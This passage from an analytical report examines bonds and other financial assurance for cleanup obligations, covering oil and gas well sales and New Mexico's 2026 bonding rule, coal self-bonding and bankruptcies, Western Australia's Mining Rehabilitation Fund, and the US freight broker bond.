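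Armitage and colleagues estimated each well's expected future revenue from its rate of decline and the price of oil or gas. A well at the 25th percentile of expected revenue was about 2 percentage points more likely to change hands in a given year than one at the 75th percentile, a large difference given the 8 percent average. For wells in the top quarter, the buyer was usually larger than the seller. The other wells usually went to smaller companies, which people in the industry call moving down the food chain.

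The study then tracked wells sold after the age of 15 over the next five to ten years. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The gap depended on who sold and who bought, according to a summary of the paper, NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The table gives approximate gaps in percentage points, compared with wells that a large firm kept.

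| Original operator | Kept the well | Sold it to a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0 | −9 |
| Medium | −3 | −9 |
| Small | −4 | −13 |

Small firms that kept their wells were only about 4 points behind large firms, while small firms that bought wells from other small firms were 13 points behind, so size doesn't explain the whole gap. Either the buyers differ from the firms that kept their wells, or sellers are getting rid of their worst wells. A rule based only on size would treat both groups the same.

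These are correlations, although careful ones. The comparisons account for a well's age, depth, location, past production and rate of decline. Armitage and colleagues also found the same pattern in sales that followed large corporate mergers, where the new owner may have been selling all its wells in a region rather than choosing particular ones. Armitage told Resources Radio that the analysis does not perfectly isolate the effect of a sale on plugging, and a seller may know things about a well that are not in the state's files.

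The sales may also have an innocent explanation, since a small company with low overheads may be better at getting a few barrels a day out of an old well. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to be producing, though they produced less, which gives this some support. But that explanation doesn't account for why the buyers were slower to plug wells that had stopped producing.

### Why a sale can pay when nobody runs the well better

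Suppose an old well will earn another $30,000 before it runs dry and then cost $76,000 to restore. Ignoring interest, it is worth minus $46,000 to a large company that is certain to pay for the restoration. It is worth $30,000 to a small company that expects to fold before the bill arrives, provided it can add the well under its existing blanket bond. Both gain from a sale at any price below $30,000, and the large company would even pay the small one up to $46,000 to take the well. The sale produces no extra oil, and the state is left with the $76,000 restoration bill.

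Suppose instead that the buyer must first post $76,000, which it will lose if it walks away. The well is then worth minus $46,000 to the buyer too, so both sides can gain from a sale only if the buyer can run the well better. A buyer that could earn $60,000 from the well would value it at minus $16,000. The seller could pay that buyer $30,000 to take the well, and both would come out ahead, with the clean-up paid for. This is the case for requiring security when a well is sold, and Armitage said several states are exploring such a requirement.

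She also pointed out the drawback that small firms pay more for financial assurance. If they pay more because they are more likely to go bankrupt, the higher price is appropriate. If it is because sureties can't tell which small firms are sound, the rule will also prevent some useful sales. Nobody has yet measured which explanation is right. Arscott interviewed six New Mexico operators. The two with bank loans secured on their reserves paid 2 and 3 percent a year for their bonds, while others reported 4 to 10 percent. The smallest had little access to sureties and put up cash. These differences seem to reflect the operators' creditworthiness, though six operators are too few to be sure.

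A check on entry misses most of this risk. The operator that drills a well meets the requirement while the well is new and profitable, when almost any operator looks sound. The liability becomes dangerous decades later, when the well earns little and somebody else owns it. The buyer may have passed its own check long ago, when it was a different size. In Texas, a company can go from 11 wells to 99 on the same $50,000 blanket bond, which adds $6.7 million in eventual restoration costs at the median cost per well. Its surety still has only $50,000 at stake, so it has no new reason to re-examine the company.

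Yearly checks would help, but they conflict with the bond's other purpose, which is to secure money for plugging. New Mexico's plugging bond lasts for the life of the wells, and a surety cannot cancel it unless another company takes its place. Sureties dislike this, according to *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick* (2025). Emerick, a former underwriter of plugging bonds who appeared for the oil industry, recommended a renewable bond, which would let a surety drop an operator whose finances had weakened. Peter Morgan, a lawyer who appeared for environmental groups, replied in Western Environmental Law Center's *Applicants' Submission of Filing Rebuttal Testimony and Exhibits* (2025) that sureties would collect premiums during the profitable years and leave when production fell, and that no sensible surety would then replace them. Morgan seems right that renewable bonds would put the plugging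 money at risk, but a surety that cannot freely cancel loses its best means of disciplining a client.

Morgan also saw merit in having the operator of a new well start with a $150,000 bond and pay a tenth of the cost each year into an account that its creditors could not reach. The bond would fall to $75,000 after five years and disappear after ten. The operator would set the money aside during the well's best years, and the money would stay with the well if it were sold. New Mexico would need new legislation to do this.

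### The case for a bond below cost

The witnesses in these exchanges were arguing over a petition that environmental groups filed with New Mexico's Oil Conservation Commission in June 2024, in case 24683. At the time, an operator could bond a single well for $25,000 plus $2 per foot of depth, or cover up to 10 active wells for $50,000 and more than 100 for $250,000. The petitioners wanted a $150,000 bond for every well that was idle or barely producing. If such wells made up 15 percent or more of an operator's total, it would have to post $150,000 for each of its wells.

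Arscott, relying on David Gerard's 2000 article *The Law and Economics of Reclamation Bonds*, argued that the best bond is often smaller than the clean-up cost. An operator that abandons a well loses its bond, but it may also face penalties, lawsuits, and the loss of its permits and of its right to move oil. If a well costs *c* to restore and those other losses come to *L*, a bond of *c − L* is enough to make the operator do the work. When *L* is larger than *c*, no bond is needed. Operators have done about 95 percent of the plugging in New Mexico, and the state has done the rest.

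A bigger bond also has costs. An operator that posts cash must pay to plug the well before it gets the deposit back. For a 5,000-foot oil well, the old rule required a $35,000 bond, which costs $292 a month if the operator's cost of capital is 10 percent a year. A $150,000 bond costs $1,250 a month. The increase raises expenses by 64 percent on a well that costs $1,500 a month to run and by 19 percent on one that costs $5,000. Arscott expected operators to plug some wells early and leave oil in the ground.

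He also objected to charging the same amount for every well. In one study, the cost of plugging New Mexico wells ranged from about $8,000 to over $1.1 million, so a flat $150,000 would be too much for many of them. The state's average cost rose from $30,000 to $163,000 over the five years to fiscal year 2024, but the state plugs leaking wells first, and those probably cost more to plug than most.

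More recent work gives the argument some support. In *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, Raimi and Cilento (2026) compared the cost of cleaning up wells with the value of the methane kept out of the air. Among the few wells with methane measurements, the clean-up cost exceeded that value in 75 to 80 percent of cases. The comparison leaves out groundwater, which accounted for nearly all of the damage in Boomhower's estimate for Texas, and Raimi and Cilento urge caution because their data are limited. Still, requiring prompt restoration of every well would probably waste money on some of them.

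Arscott's most effective example concerned the 15 percent threshold. An operator has ten wells, of which eight are highly productive, one is older and weaker, and one is idle. Under the petition it would post $150,000 for the idle well and $250,000 for the other nine, or $400,000 in total. If the older well declined enough to count as marginal, a fifth of the operator's wells would be marginal or idle, which is above the threshold. The operator would then have to post $150,000 for each of the ten wells, or $1.5 million, even though nothing about the eight productive wells had changed.

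### The replies

Morgan answered that Arscott had taken Gerard out of context, and that Gerard's claim about low bonds holds only where regulators can refuse permits to operators with a record of breaking the rules. If a state weakens one tool, it has to strengthen another, but the industry's witnesses had opposed both larger bonds and stronger limits on permits and transfers.

Another weakness of the formula *c − L* is that the bond would have to grow as the operator declined, just when it could least afford it. The other losses, *L*, are large for a company with good wells and plans to drill more, but they shrink towards nothing as its last wells run dry. The sales that Armitage and colleagues documented often move old wells to firms with less revenue to protect, where *L* is probably smaller. The 95 percent figure also excludes wells that nobody has plugged.

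Arscott took New Mexico's vertical wells that would have counted as marginal in mid-2017 and followed them to November 2024. Of 7,844 wells, 6,260 produced next to nothing afterwards. Operators had plugged only 2,561 of those, leaving about 3,700 unplugged after more than seven years of almost no production. But 336 of the 7,844 went on to produce at least 10,000 barrels each, counting gas as the equivalent amount of oil, and Arscott cites these as evidence that a low-producing well can be worth keeping. Morgan responded that waiting for such a revival is a gamble, which operators are free to take as long as they, and not the state, cover the loss.

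Emerick, giving the industry's evidence on the cost to small operators, said that a surety may want an operator to have working capital of at least a quarter of the bond, or $37,500 on a $150,000 bond, and that many could not show it. Otherwise the surety might ask for collateral worth 50 to 100 percent of the bond. Morgan replied that an operator without $37,500 per well cannot afford to plug its wells either, and that the state should take it as a warning if sureties refuse such companies.

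The warning may have more to do with operators' finances than with their care, though. Emerick said underwriting depends mainly on an operator's financial stability and years in business. Morgan predicted that operators with a history of plugging their wells would still find bonds easily, but the other factors he listed were the revenue left in the wells, expenses and cash reserves. A surety that holds collateral for the full amount has no money at risk, so it has no reason to ask how careful the operator is. Sureties may also refuse some operators, however good, because they could never cancel the bond. Full-cost bonds in New Mexico would probably separate operators that can pay from those that can't, which would help taxpayers. It is much less clear whether they would also favour careful operators over careless ones of equal wealth.

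The producers' association told the commission that there was "not a shred of evidence" that bond increases in other states had reduced orphaning. The fall in orphan wells in Texas contradicts that, though Texas was only making a modest bond universal, and requiring a bond near full cost is a much bigger step. The petitioners cited Texas and North Dakota to argue that total production would hold up, but the increases there were also far smaller in dollars. Their own technical expert accepted that some companies would suffer and that "the orphaning would happen sooner." Morgan thought the state would end up with those wells anyway.

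### What New Mexico decided

The New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission sided mostly with the petitioners in its *Rule Making Order and Reasons for the Action Taken* (2026), issued on 16 July. It refused the industry's request for a rehearing in August. According to its *Order Denying NMOGA's Motion for Rehearing* (2026), the record will allow a court to review the decision. The producers argue that the legislature's $250,000 limit on blanket bonds rules out the new per-well requirements, but the commission accepted the petitioners' view that it may create separate categories for riskier wells.

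Under the New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission's *Proposed Final Rule Amendments* (2026), anyone who takes over a low-producing well must first post $150,000 for it, unless a single-well bond already covers it. A well counts as low-producing if it ran for fewer than 180 days and produced less than 1,000 barrels in twelve months. This requirement begins on the rule's effective date, which had not been set in that text. From May 2029, operators must post the same amount for every low-producing well they hold, including those they did not buy.

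The commission changed the threshold that Arscott criticized. Starting in May 2029, it will be 20 percent and will count only idle and temporarily abandoned wells. When the older well in his ten-well example declined, the operator would post $150,000 for that well, $150,000 for the idle one and $250,000 for the other eight, a total of $550,000 instead of $1.5 million. But if the older well stopped producing altogether, two of the ten wells would be idle and the operator would have to post $1.5 million.

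A threshold based on idle wells reflects an operator's conduct more closely than anything in the Texas blanket bond, because an operator can stay below it by plugging wells. It is still harsher on small operators, since a five-well company reaches the threshold with one idle well, while a company with 500 wells can have 99 idle wells without reaching it.

For wells that are producing normally, the commission scrapped the sliding scale, so any operator that wants a blanket bond must now post $250,000. The increase depends only on the operator's size. A company with ten active wells must post five times as much as before, while one with 200 will still post $1,250 per well.

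New Mexico has made the best attempt to check operators' conduct, and it does so separately from bonds. Its regulator looks at whether an operator complies with the rules before approving a drilling permit or a change of operator. Until now, a company with up to 100 wells could leave up to two of them, or half its wells if that was fewer, idle in breach of the plugging rules and still count as compliant. The new rule removes that allowance, except for operators working to an agreed or ordered schedule. It also bars operators with unstable finances from buying ageing wells, according to News From The States. These changes give New Mexico something like the power to refuse permits that Gerard's argument for low bonds requires, alongside the higher bonds.

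The requirement at the point of sale should stop a company from passing a well that has almost stopped producing to a buyer with no money to plug it. It will not cover a well sold earlier, while it still produces a few barrels a day. When that well declines, the buyer will owe $150,000 that it may be unable to raise, and the seller will no longer be involved. The rule also does not cover wells on federal land.

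## When the firm's own balance sheet is the security: coal and hardrock mining

New Mexico's new rule sets money aside for an ageing well before its owner runs out of money. US coal regulation, by contrast, has for decades let the largest companies guarantee their clean-up with their own assets. Coal therefore tests the fifth condition, that the security does not fail together with the firm. Coal also provides evidence on how assurance affects big operators, for which the oil and gas evidence is thin because the Texas reform had no measurable effect on them.

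### How a coal bond is set and released

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 aims to secure the full cost of restoring the land, while most oil bonds cover far less than that. Before issuing a permit, the regulator, usually a state agency, approves the operator's plan for restoring the site and estimates what it would cost the agency to do the work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the regulator considers the operator's own estimate, the terrain, the geology, the water and how easily plants will grow back. The operator must post a bond for the estimated amount, with a minimum of $10,000. It can bond a large site in sections if it files the bond for each section before digging there.

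Regulators revise the bond amount as the mine grows and prices change. GAO reported that Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million in 2017 because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour. In Utah, a 2014 review concluded that a mine needed to add $195,000 to its $445,000 bond. The operator, which had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, never posted the additional amount.

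The operator gets the bond back in stages as it restores the land. For each release, it has to advertise its application and write to its neighbours, and an inspector visits before the regulator decides. Once plants are established, the regulator keeps enough to pay someone else to replant, and it releases nothing at that stage while the site is washing too much sediment into streams. On a $10 million cash bond, the operator gets back 60 percent, or $6 million, after regrading, whereas a company that has only promised to pay gets no money back because it deposited none.

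The original bond leaves out some of the largest costs. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine they expect to pollute water over the long term, so the bond includes nothing for treating such pollution. If it appears late in the mine's life, the regulator has to ask for more money when the operator may have little left.

### The companies that could simply promise

Early drafts of the self-bonding rule gave more weight to conduct than the rule that eventually took effect. In 1978 the Interior Department's surface mining office proposed requiring ten years of compliance with mining law. The 1979 rule capped self-bonds at a sixth of net worth, closer to the ratio sureties used, and required a lien on property worth at least as much as the bond. Industry groups sued, arguing that the rules unduly favoured large operators. The office's 1983 replacement dropped the lien and raised the cap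 to a quarter of tangible net worth.

When the office issued that rule, it responded to a commenter who argued that a government accepting self-bonds was acting as the public's surety and should study an applicant's record of violations. The office agreed that regulators should consider the record, but left them to decide how. It treated wealth as the sign of a safe company, citing an accountants' study in which firms worth $10 million or more failed much less often than others. It accepted that most independent mine owners would probably not qualify.

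Another commenter pointed to the Blue Coal Company, which had gone bankrupt although it would probably have passed the new tests, and warned that one failure of that size could do more environmental damage than many small ones. The office answered that a company with net worth four times its self-bond should still have enough assets to pay.

That cushion is thinner than it sounds, because the rule lets a company owe up to 2.5 times its net worth. A company at that limit with $4 billion of net worth has $10 billion of debts and $14 billion of assets, and it can self-bond $1 billion. If its assets lose 29 percent of their value, the whole $4 billion is gone. A coal company's main assets are its mines and the coal in them, which lose value when the coal price falls. The office left coal in the ground out of one of its tests because the coal's value depends on the market, but still counted it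 in the net worth behind the four-to-one ratio.

### What happened in 2015 and 2016

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, then the three largest US coal companies, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had about $2.3 billion of self-bonds, according to *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for a network of western community groups that campaigned against the practice. Peabody accounted for $1.2 billion, Alpha for $655 million and Arch for $486 million. After its bankruptcy, Peabody cut the stated value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion.

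Arch and Peabody had kept their self-bonds through a gap in the rule. Regulators had to assess only the company that gave the guarantee, and both companies used a subsidiary whose accounts looked healthier than the parent's. The parents had pledged those subsidiaries to secure their own borrowing, so the subsidiaries went bankrupt with them. GAO also found that the accounts covered only past finances, and that a state might not know how much a company had self-bonded in other states, although the cap applied to its self-bonds nationwide.

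Wyoming noticed that Alpha was in trouble, and in 2015 ordered it to replace a $411 million self-bond. A company that no longer qualifies to self-bond has 90 days to find another bond, or it must stop mining and start restoring the land. Alpha filed for bankruptcy without replacing the bond, citing the demands of Wyoming and West Virginia. Wyoming then let it keep mining with no valid security, judging that Alpha was more likely to restore the land if it stayed in operation. In return, the state got a priority claim of $61 million, or 15 cents for each dollar of the bond. The self-bond was replaced about 17 months after the order.

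West Virginia was in a weaker position. Alpha had $244 million of self-bonds there, covering about 500 sites, while the state's reclamation funds held only $156.5 million, according to the West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Follow-up Report on Prior Audit Findings & Recommendations* (2019). The state negotiated a gradual reduction in Alpha's self-bonds and has since stopped accepting self-bonds.

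Neither state could afford to enforce its rule. A regulator risks little by ordering a small operator to close, but closing Alpha's mines could have left the public with the whole reclamation bill. The threat of forfeiture, which is supposed to make operators careful, was therefore weakest against the largest firms.

The public did not have to pay on these self-bonds. All three companies agreed to replace them as they left bankruptcy, mostly with surety bonds, and they kept mining. Cohn's figures for Colorado, New Mexico, North Dakota and Wyoming show how the group changed.

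| Who gave the guarantee | Self-bonds, 2015 | Self-bonds, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Peabody | $935 million | 0 |
| Arch | $486 million | 0 |
| Alpha | $411 million | 0 |
| Cloud Peak | $200 million | 0 |
| Five power companies, joined by the construction group Kiewit | $533 million | $577 million |
| Total | $2,565 million | $577 million |

The guarantors that remained generally had better credit ratings than those that left, and most earn their money by selling electricity. Their guarantees should be less likely to fail when the coal price falls.

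After the switch to surety bonds, outsiders with their own money at stake also had to examine the big coal companies. Cohn took their terms as a sign that the industry could easily afford real bonds. Cloud Peak's sureties accepted collateral worth 15 percent of its bonds in 2016 and lowered that to 5.5 percent in October 2017. Westmoreland Coal also reported that sureties were asking it for less collateral. Westmoreland filed for bankruptcy in October 2018 and Cloud Peak in May 2019. The sureties were supposed to be good at judging solvency, but they had been easing their terms for two companies that were close to failing.

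GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonding for coal. The Interior Department had already withdrawn its 2016 advice that states stop accepting new self-bonds. In July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the 1983 tests, so a state that allows self-bonds can accept them from any company that passes.

### How the liabilities moved

Some coal companies began moving their obligations elsewhere years before they went bankrupt. *Bankruptcy as Bailout* (Macey and Salovaara 2019) uses securities filings and reorganisation plans to trace the debts of four of the largest producers. Between 2012 and 2017, these companies shed almost $5.2 billion of environmental and retiree obligations, or 22 percent of all the debt they discharged. About $1.9 billion of the $5.2 billion was environmental.

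In 2007 Peabody spun off Patriot Coal with 13 percent of its coal reserves but 40 percent of its healthcare obligations, along with $233 million of environmental clean-up costs. A year later, Arch passed 12 percent of its assets and 97 percent of its retiree and healthcare liabilities to Patriot. Patriot went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015. In its own bankruptcy, Peabody also left hundreds of millions of dollars of environmental obligations with a subsidiary, Gold Fields, which had about $6 million to meet claims of almost $13 billion. At least $745 million of those claims were environmental, and if every claim had ranked equally, about $340,000 would have gone to them.

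These figures show that a large company can pass every financial test and later move the obligation into a company that could not. They measure debts, so they are not evidence that Peabody or Arch ran their mines badly. Macey and Salovaara doubt that ranking clean-up claims ahead of lenders, as Texas does, is enough on its own, because the priority is worthless once a parent has moved the assets out of the company that owes the money. They also want courts to look further back for improper transfers and to check that a successor company can survive.

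In October 2015, as Patriot broke up, a weaker firm called ERP Environmental Fund acquired more than 100 of its mining permits, most of them in West Virginia. Engineering News' *Virginia Conservation Legacy Fund to buy bankrupt Patriot's remaining assets* reported that the buyers might take on more than $400 million of liabilities, including workers' compensation, black lung benefits and environmental work. They also agreed to take over or replace the surety bonds, so on paper the mines were still bonded.

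ERP struggled almost from the start. The state refused its request for money set aside for reclamation, and by early 2020 it had run out of cash, Patterson reported for West Virginia Public Broadcasting. It laid off its whole workforce that March. By then it had 160 violations and had failed to comply with 118 orders to stop work, according to Coal Age's *WVDEP Files Suit Against ERP Environmental Fund*. The state had also issued 41 orders requiring ERP to show why its permits should not be revoked.

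Blackjewel's case was similar. It bought the Eagle Butte and Belle Ayr mines in Wyoming from Contura, the successor to Alpha, in what Cohn called a distressed sale. Before it went bankrupt, Blackjewel had obtained 71 percent of its permits from other bankrupt coal companies, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *For Fossil Fuel Companies, Bankruptcy Is a Bailout* (2020). Selling a mine out of bankruptcy keeps it open and postpones the clean-up, which suits the seller, its lenders and often the regulator. But the companies willing to buy such mines may be those with the least to lose, as with the small firms that buy worn-out oil wells.

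### One surety and one pool in West Virginia

ERP did have surety bonds, which should have protected the state when the company failed, but a surety can fail too. Alabama held $760,000 of bonds on four mines from a surety that failed, and had collected $127,000 by May 2017.

The risk was much larger in West Virginia because one company had written most of the bonds. The West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021) found that Indemnity National Insurance Company had issued about $620 million of the state's coal bonds, or 66.9 percent, and that five companies together had issued 90.7 percent. Several other states limit how much one surety may write, but West Virginia did not. Indemnity had $125 million of bonds on ERP alone, about a fifth of its coal bonds in the state. Officials feared that calling in those bonds would bankrupt Indemnity and leave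 many other mines without cover.

Indemnity could also do little about ERP once it had written the bonds. Federal rules bar a surety from cancelling a coal bond during its term, except for land the operator has not yet disturbed. New Mexico has a similar rule for wells.

West Virginia coal operators post bonds of $1,000 to $5,000 an acre, limits that the legislature set in 2001. The auditor estimated that these bonds cover about 10 percent of the cost of restoring a site. A state pool backs the bonds, and a tax of 27.9 cents on each ton of coal is supposed to supply most of the rest. DeSmog's *West Virginia and Other States Relying on 'House of Cards'* (2020) reported that in January 2019 the pool's main fund held $61.6 million and its water treatment fund held $112.4 million. If ERP's bonds covered the average share of its costs, restoring its sites would have cost more than $1 billion.

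The state therefore avoided calling in the bonds, as Wyoming had avoided closing Alpha, and asked a court to appoint a receiver to run ERP's sites. But a federal judge stopped the receiver from surface mining one site in 2022, and in 2023 blocked the transfer of a permit to another company that wanted to mine there, according to Law360. In 2021, after environmental groups sued, the Interior Department told West Virginia that its coal mine cleanup programme violated federal law (Greenwire, *U.S. Interior Dept. orders W.Va. to bolster coal mine cleanup program*, 2021).

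A pool has a problem similar to the one that undid self-bonding. It raises money from the coal that companies dig, so its income falls when the market shrinks, just as more members fail. Some members were also behind on payments, and in May 2021, 70 companies owed $5.3 million in reclamation tax. Under its own permitting handbook, the state should not renew the permits of companies behind on this tax, and the auditor had to recommend that it follow the handbook.

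The state also did not always collect the extra security that its rules required. A mine that wants to stay idle beyond the normal limit must post a bond for the full cost of restoration. The auditor found 61 permits past that limit, and only five had full bonds. Restoring the other 56 would cost about $279 million.

West Virginia did try to reward careful operators. A company that won an award for good reclamation could post smaller bonds, and at least 52 companies reduced their bonds this way, by a total of $14.3 million. Two of the 52 are known to have forfeited 41 permits between them. On nine of these sites, the state collected $952,880 from the bonds and had spent $4.5 million on restoration by August 2019. The auditor did not compare the award winners with other companies, so the discount may still have gone to better operators on average. But it was poorly designed, because a discount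 for good conduct can work only if someone keeps checking that conduct. A single award never expired and could reduce the bonds on every site the company owned, and the state kept no full list of which companies had won awards or who had given them.

### Did any of this keep careless miners out?

There is little evidence either way. GAO's 2018 report and the West Virginia audits count dollars, permits and forfeitures, while Macey and Salovaara add up discharged debts. None of these sources compares the exit rates of careful and careless operators of the same size, or the reclamation records of companies with different kinds of bond.

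GAO reported that most of the coal assurances regulators collected on between 2007 and 2016 were in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. State officials attributed this partly to the large number of mines there, including small ones whose operators had fewer resources. That agrees with the Texas finding that small firms leave the most unfinished work. But forfeiture counts leave out the largest risks, since Alpha, Arch and Peabody forfeited none of their $2.3 billion of self-bonds because regulators gave them time to find replacements.

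A better test looks feasible. Large surface mines in Montana and Wyoming work the same coal basin, but Montana does not accept self-bonds, while Wyoming let its largest producers rely on them. Regulators must fully inspect every active mine about once a quarter, so both states should have records of violations. If outside underwriting keeps careless large operators out, or makes them behave, Montana's mines should have had fewer violations per acre than Wyoming's and restored their land faster. A researcher could also check whether the mines whose owners replaced self-bonds in 2016 and 2017 improved once a surety had money at risk.

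### Hardrock mines

Hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper, face the same price swings. In 2001, after several operators went bankrupt, the Bureau of Land Management stopped accepting new self-bonds for hardrock mines on its land. It reasoned that self-bonds were less secure than other assurances, especially when commodity prices fluctuate, and that any company sound enough to self-bond could easily get another kind of assurance. The coal companies' move to surety bonds 15 years later supports this second point. In comments on Idaho's mining rules, the Idaho Conservation League (2019) quoted a 2005 report of a case in which corporate guarantees "lost all their value when the operator went bankrupt."

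Reclamation bonds may not cover a spill of toxic waste. Section 108(b) of the 1980 Superfund law requires the EPA to make industries that handle hazardous substances post financial assurance in line with the risk they pose. The EPA did little for decades, then proposed a rule for hardrock mines in January 2017 after environmental groups went to court. The rule would have let mines with better pollution controls post less, which would have tied the amount to conduct more closely than an ordinary coal bond does.

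In December 2017, under a new administration, the EPA decided not to issue the rule. It argued that existing federal and state programmes and modern mining practice already made it unlikely that taxpayers would have to pay to clean up operating mines. Much of the past damage came from mines that had worked under weaker rules or none.

Environmental groups sued again, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019). The court accepted the EPA's view that "risk" in this section could mean the risk that the public would have to pay, rather than the risk to health or the environment. On that reading, a careless mine that can pay for its pollution gives the EPA no reason to demand security. The agency could decide whether to require security without considering whether a requirement would keep careless companies out.

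### Western Australia gives the bonds back

Western Australia went further and gave up most of its mining bonds. Until 2013, its government held performance bonds as security that miners would restore their sites. That July it introduced the Mining Rehabilitation Fund, which was voluntary at first. Miners now pay a yearly levy into this common fund instead. McGinn's *Billion up for rehab fund* reported that the state later returned a billion dollars of bonds to miners.

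Each holder of a mining tenement (land licensed for mining or exploration) reports how much land it has disturbed. The state converts this into an estimated cost of restoration and charges 1 percent of it each year. Holders whose estimate is A$50,000 or less must report but pay nothing, according to the WA Government's *About the Mining Rehabilitation Fund*. The fund pays for a site only after the operator has failed to restore it and the state has tried and failed to recover the money. Interest on the fund pays for its running costs and for repairing old abandoned mines.

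The levy removes the barrier that drove small operators out of Texas, because a new miner does not need a surety, a bank or a large deposit. But no outside provider examines the miner before it starts, and a careless company pays the same as a careful one with the same land disturbance. Many of the state's largest projects are outside the system. The levy does not apply to tenements held under State Agreements, which are special contracts between the government and the developers of major projects (Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration, *Mining Rehabilitation Fund 10-year review*, 2025).

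A miner can lower its levy by restoring land early, but the incentive is weak. If a site would cost A$1 million to restore and the miner's cost of capital is 5 percent, putting the work off for a year saves A$50,000 and costs only A$10,000 in levy, so the levy alone will not persuade the miner to start.

The state has published more about the fund's money than about its effect on miners. The Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Mining Rehabilitation Fund yearly report now available* (2023) reports that the state levied A$42.8 million in the year to June 2023 and that the fund held A$291.2 million at the end of it. At a rate of 1 percent, that levy implies restoration costs of about A$4.3 billion, so the fund held roughly 7 percent of what its paying members might eventually owe. The levy rose to A$47.1 million the following year.

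The fund's A$291 million is much less than the A$1 billion of bonds the state gave back, but it can be spent on whichever site fails, whereas each bond covered only one miner's obligations and most miners never default. The fund will be enough as long as failures are few or small, but a slump that bankrupted several large members together could empty it, as officials feared in West Virginia.

Self-reporting seems to have worked reasonably well. Officials checked 1,665 tenements in 2022–23, and the reports for 203 of them, or 12 percent, had to be amended. The corrections led to about A$377,000 in extra levies and A$13,000 in refunds. The net gain was less than 1 percent of the total levy, so the errors officials found were mostly small.

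A statutory review of the fund's first ten years was favourable. Stakeholders agreed that the fund had reduced the risks from abandoned mines, according to MacNamara (2024), in *10-year review of WA's Mine Rehabilitation Fund*. But their opinions cannot show whether miners became more or less careful after the bonds were removed, and they may also have liked the fund because it freed up their cash.

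Western Australia publishes yearly spreadsheets of the hectares that miners have disturbed and restored, but the figures come from the fund's own reports, so they begin only when the bonds were being phased out. Properly testing whether bonds reduced abandonment would require the state's older inspection files, to compare sites bonded before 2013 with similar sites that opened under the levy.

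## Flat requirements: freight brokers and truck insurance

Two US trucking rules, like Western Australia's levy, require an amount that doesn't depend on how careful the operator is. Every freight broker has needed a $75,000 bond or trust fund since October 2013. Most trucking companies that carry other people's goods between states have needed at least $750,000 of liability insurance since January 1985.

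A flat amount can still screen out careless firms if the surety or insurer charges them more or refuses to cover them, as the insurers of Michigan's fuel tanks did. If it does neither, the requirement is just an entry fee, which burdens the smallest firms most.

### What the broker bond protects

A freight broker finds a truck for a company with goods to move. The company pays the broker, which keeps a share and pays the trucker. If the broker doesn't pay, the trucker can claim the money from the broker's bond. The bond doesn't cover people hurt in road accidents, so a careless broker here means one that takes on loads it may be unable to pay truckers for.

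Federal regulators set the bond for freight brokers at $5,000 in the 1930s and raised it to $10,000 in 1977. In 2012 Congress raised it to $75,000 and extended it to freight forwarders, which collect shipments and take responsibility for delivering them. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which licenses both trades, required the new amount from 1 October 2013 and began revoking the licences of firms without it that December. FMCSA (2013) assumed that a bond would cost 1 percent of its face value, or $750 a year, and estimated the total cost at about $15.9 million a year.

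A flat bond amount suits few brokers. A broker that buys $1 million of trucking a year and pays after 30 days owes truckers about $82,000 at any time, and the bond covers most of that. If the broker buys $15 million a year, it owes about $1.2 million, and the same bond covers 6 percent. As with the blanket bonds on oil wells, the largest operators have the least coverage for each dollar they owe.

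### How many brokers left

James Lamb led the Association of Independent Property Brokers & Agents (AIPBA), a small brokers' group that fought the bond increase in court. According to Overdrive's *35% of brokers have authority revoked in bond increase measure* (2013), Lamb counted 7,561 fewer active brokers on 10 December than on 1 December, a fall of 35 percent. Two days later, *Bond Fallout Could Mean One-Third Fewer Brokers in 2014* (Greene, 2013) reported 8,180 revocations among 21,700 brokers, or 38 percent.

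A figure of 46 percent has also circulated. It probably comes from AIPBA's count in January 2014, when 8,218 brokers and 1,583 freight forwarders had lost their licences. Their total of 9,801 is 46 percent of the 21,375 brokers active in September 2013, but a percentage of brokers should not include forwarders.

The official numbers support the lower figure. The first three rows below come from FMCSA's *Registration and Financial Security Requirements for Brokers of Property and Freight Forwarders* (2015). The last row, which counts registered firms, comes from FMCSA (2026).

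| Date | Brokers | Freight forwarders |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 21,375 | 2,351 |
| December 2013 | 13,839 | 925 |
| December 2014 | 15,471 | 1,208 |
| December 2025 | 25,127 | 1,875 |

The number of brokers fell by 35 percent in three months and was still down 28 percent a year later. The net fall of 7,536 is smaller than AIPBA's count of revocations, presumably because other brokers were joining or regaining their licences. The number of forwarders, which had not needed a comparable bond before, fell by 61 percent.

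By the end of 2025 there were 18 percent more brokers than before the increase, but the small ones had not necessarily come back. The 2012 law also required trucking companies that pass loads to other truckers to get a broker's licence. AIPBA's successor, the Small Business in Transportation Coalition, attributes the recovery to those companies. Greene gives the claim some support, since many of the roughly 2,000 brokers who joined in 2013 were truckers of this kind. FMCSA (2021) called the claim unsupported. A breakdown of the new licences by type of firm would settle the question.

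### Were they the brokers that did not pay?

The Transportation Intermediaries Association (TIA), a rival brokers' group that had backed the increase, said many of the lost brokers were not doing business anyway. Its spokesman, Chris Burroughs, told Overdrive that the database "had a lot of scrubbing to do" and that the divide was between funded and under-funded brokers, not big and small ones. According to CCJ, a trucking magazine, he also said that 70 percent of TIA's members had revenue below $2 million and that the increase had barely affected them.

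A reply posted under an article in The Truckers Report, evidently on AIPBA's behalf, pointed out that all of these brokers had been paying to keep their old bonds. Those payments are weak evidence that the brokers were active, because the old bond could be cheap. Werner Enterprises, a large trucking company that also brokers freight, paid $77 a year for its $10,000 bond. Some small brokers paid far more, though. Sue Cuthbertson told FMCSA that hers had cost $900.

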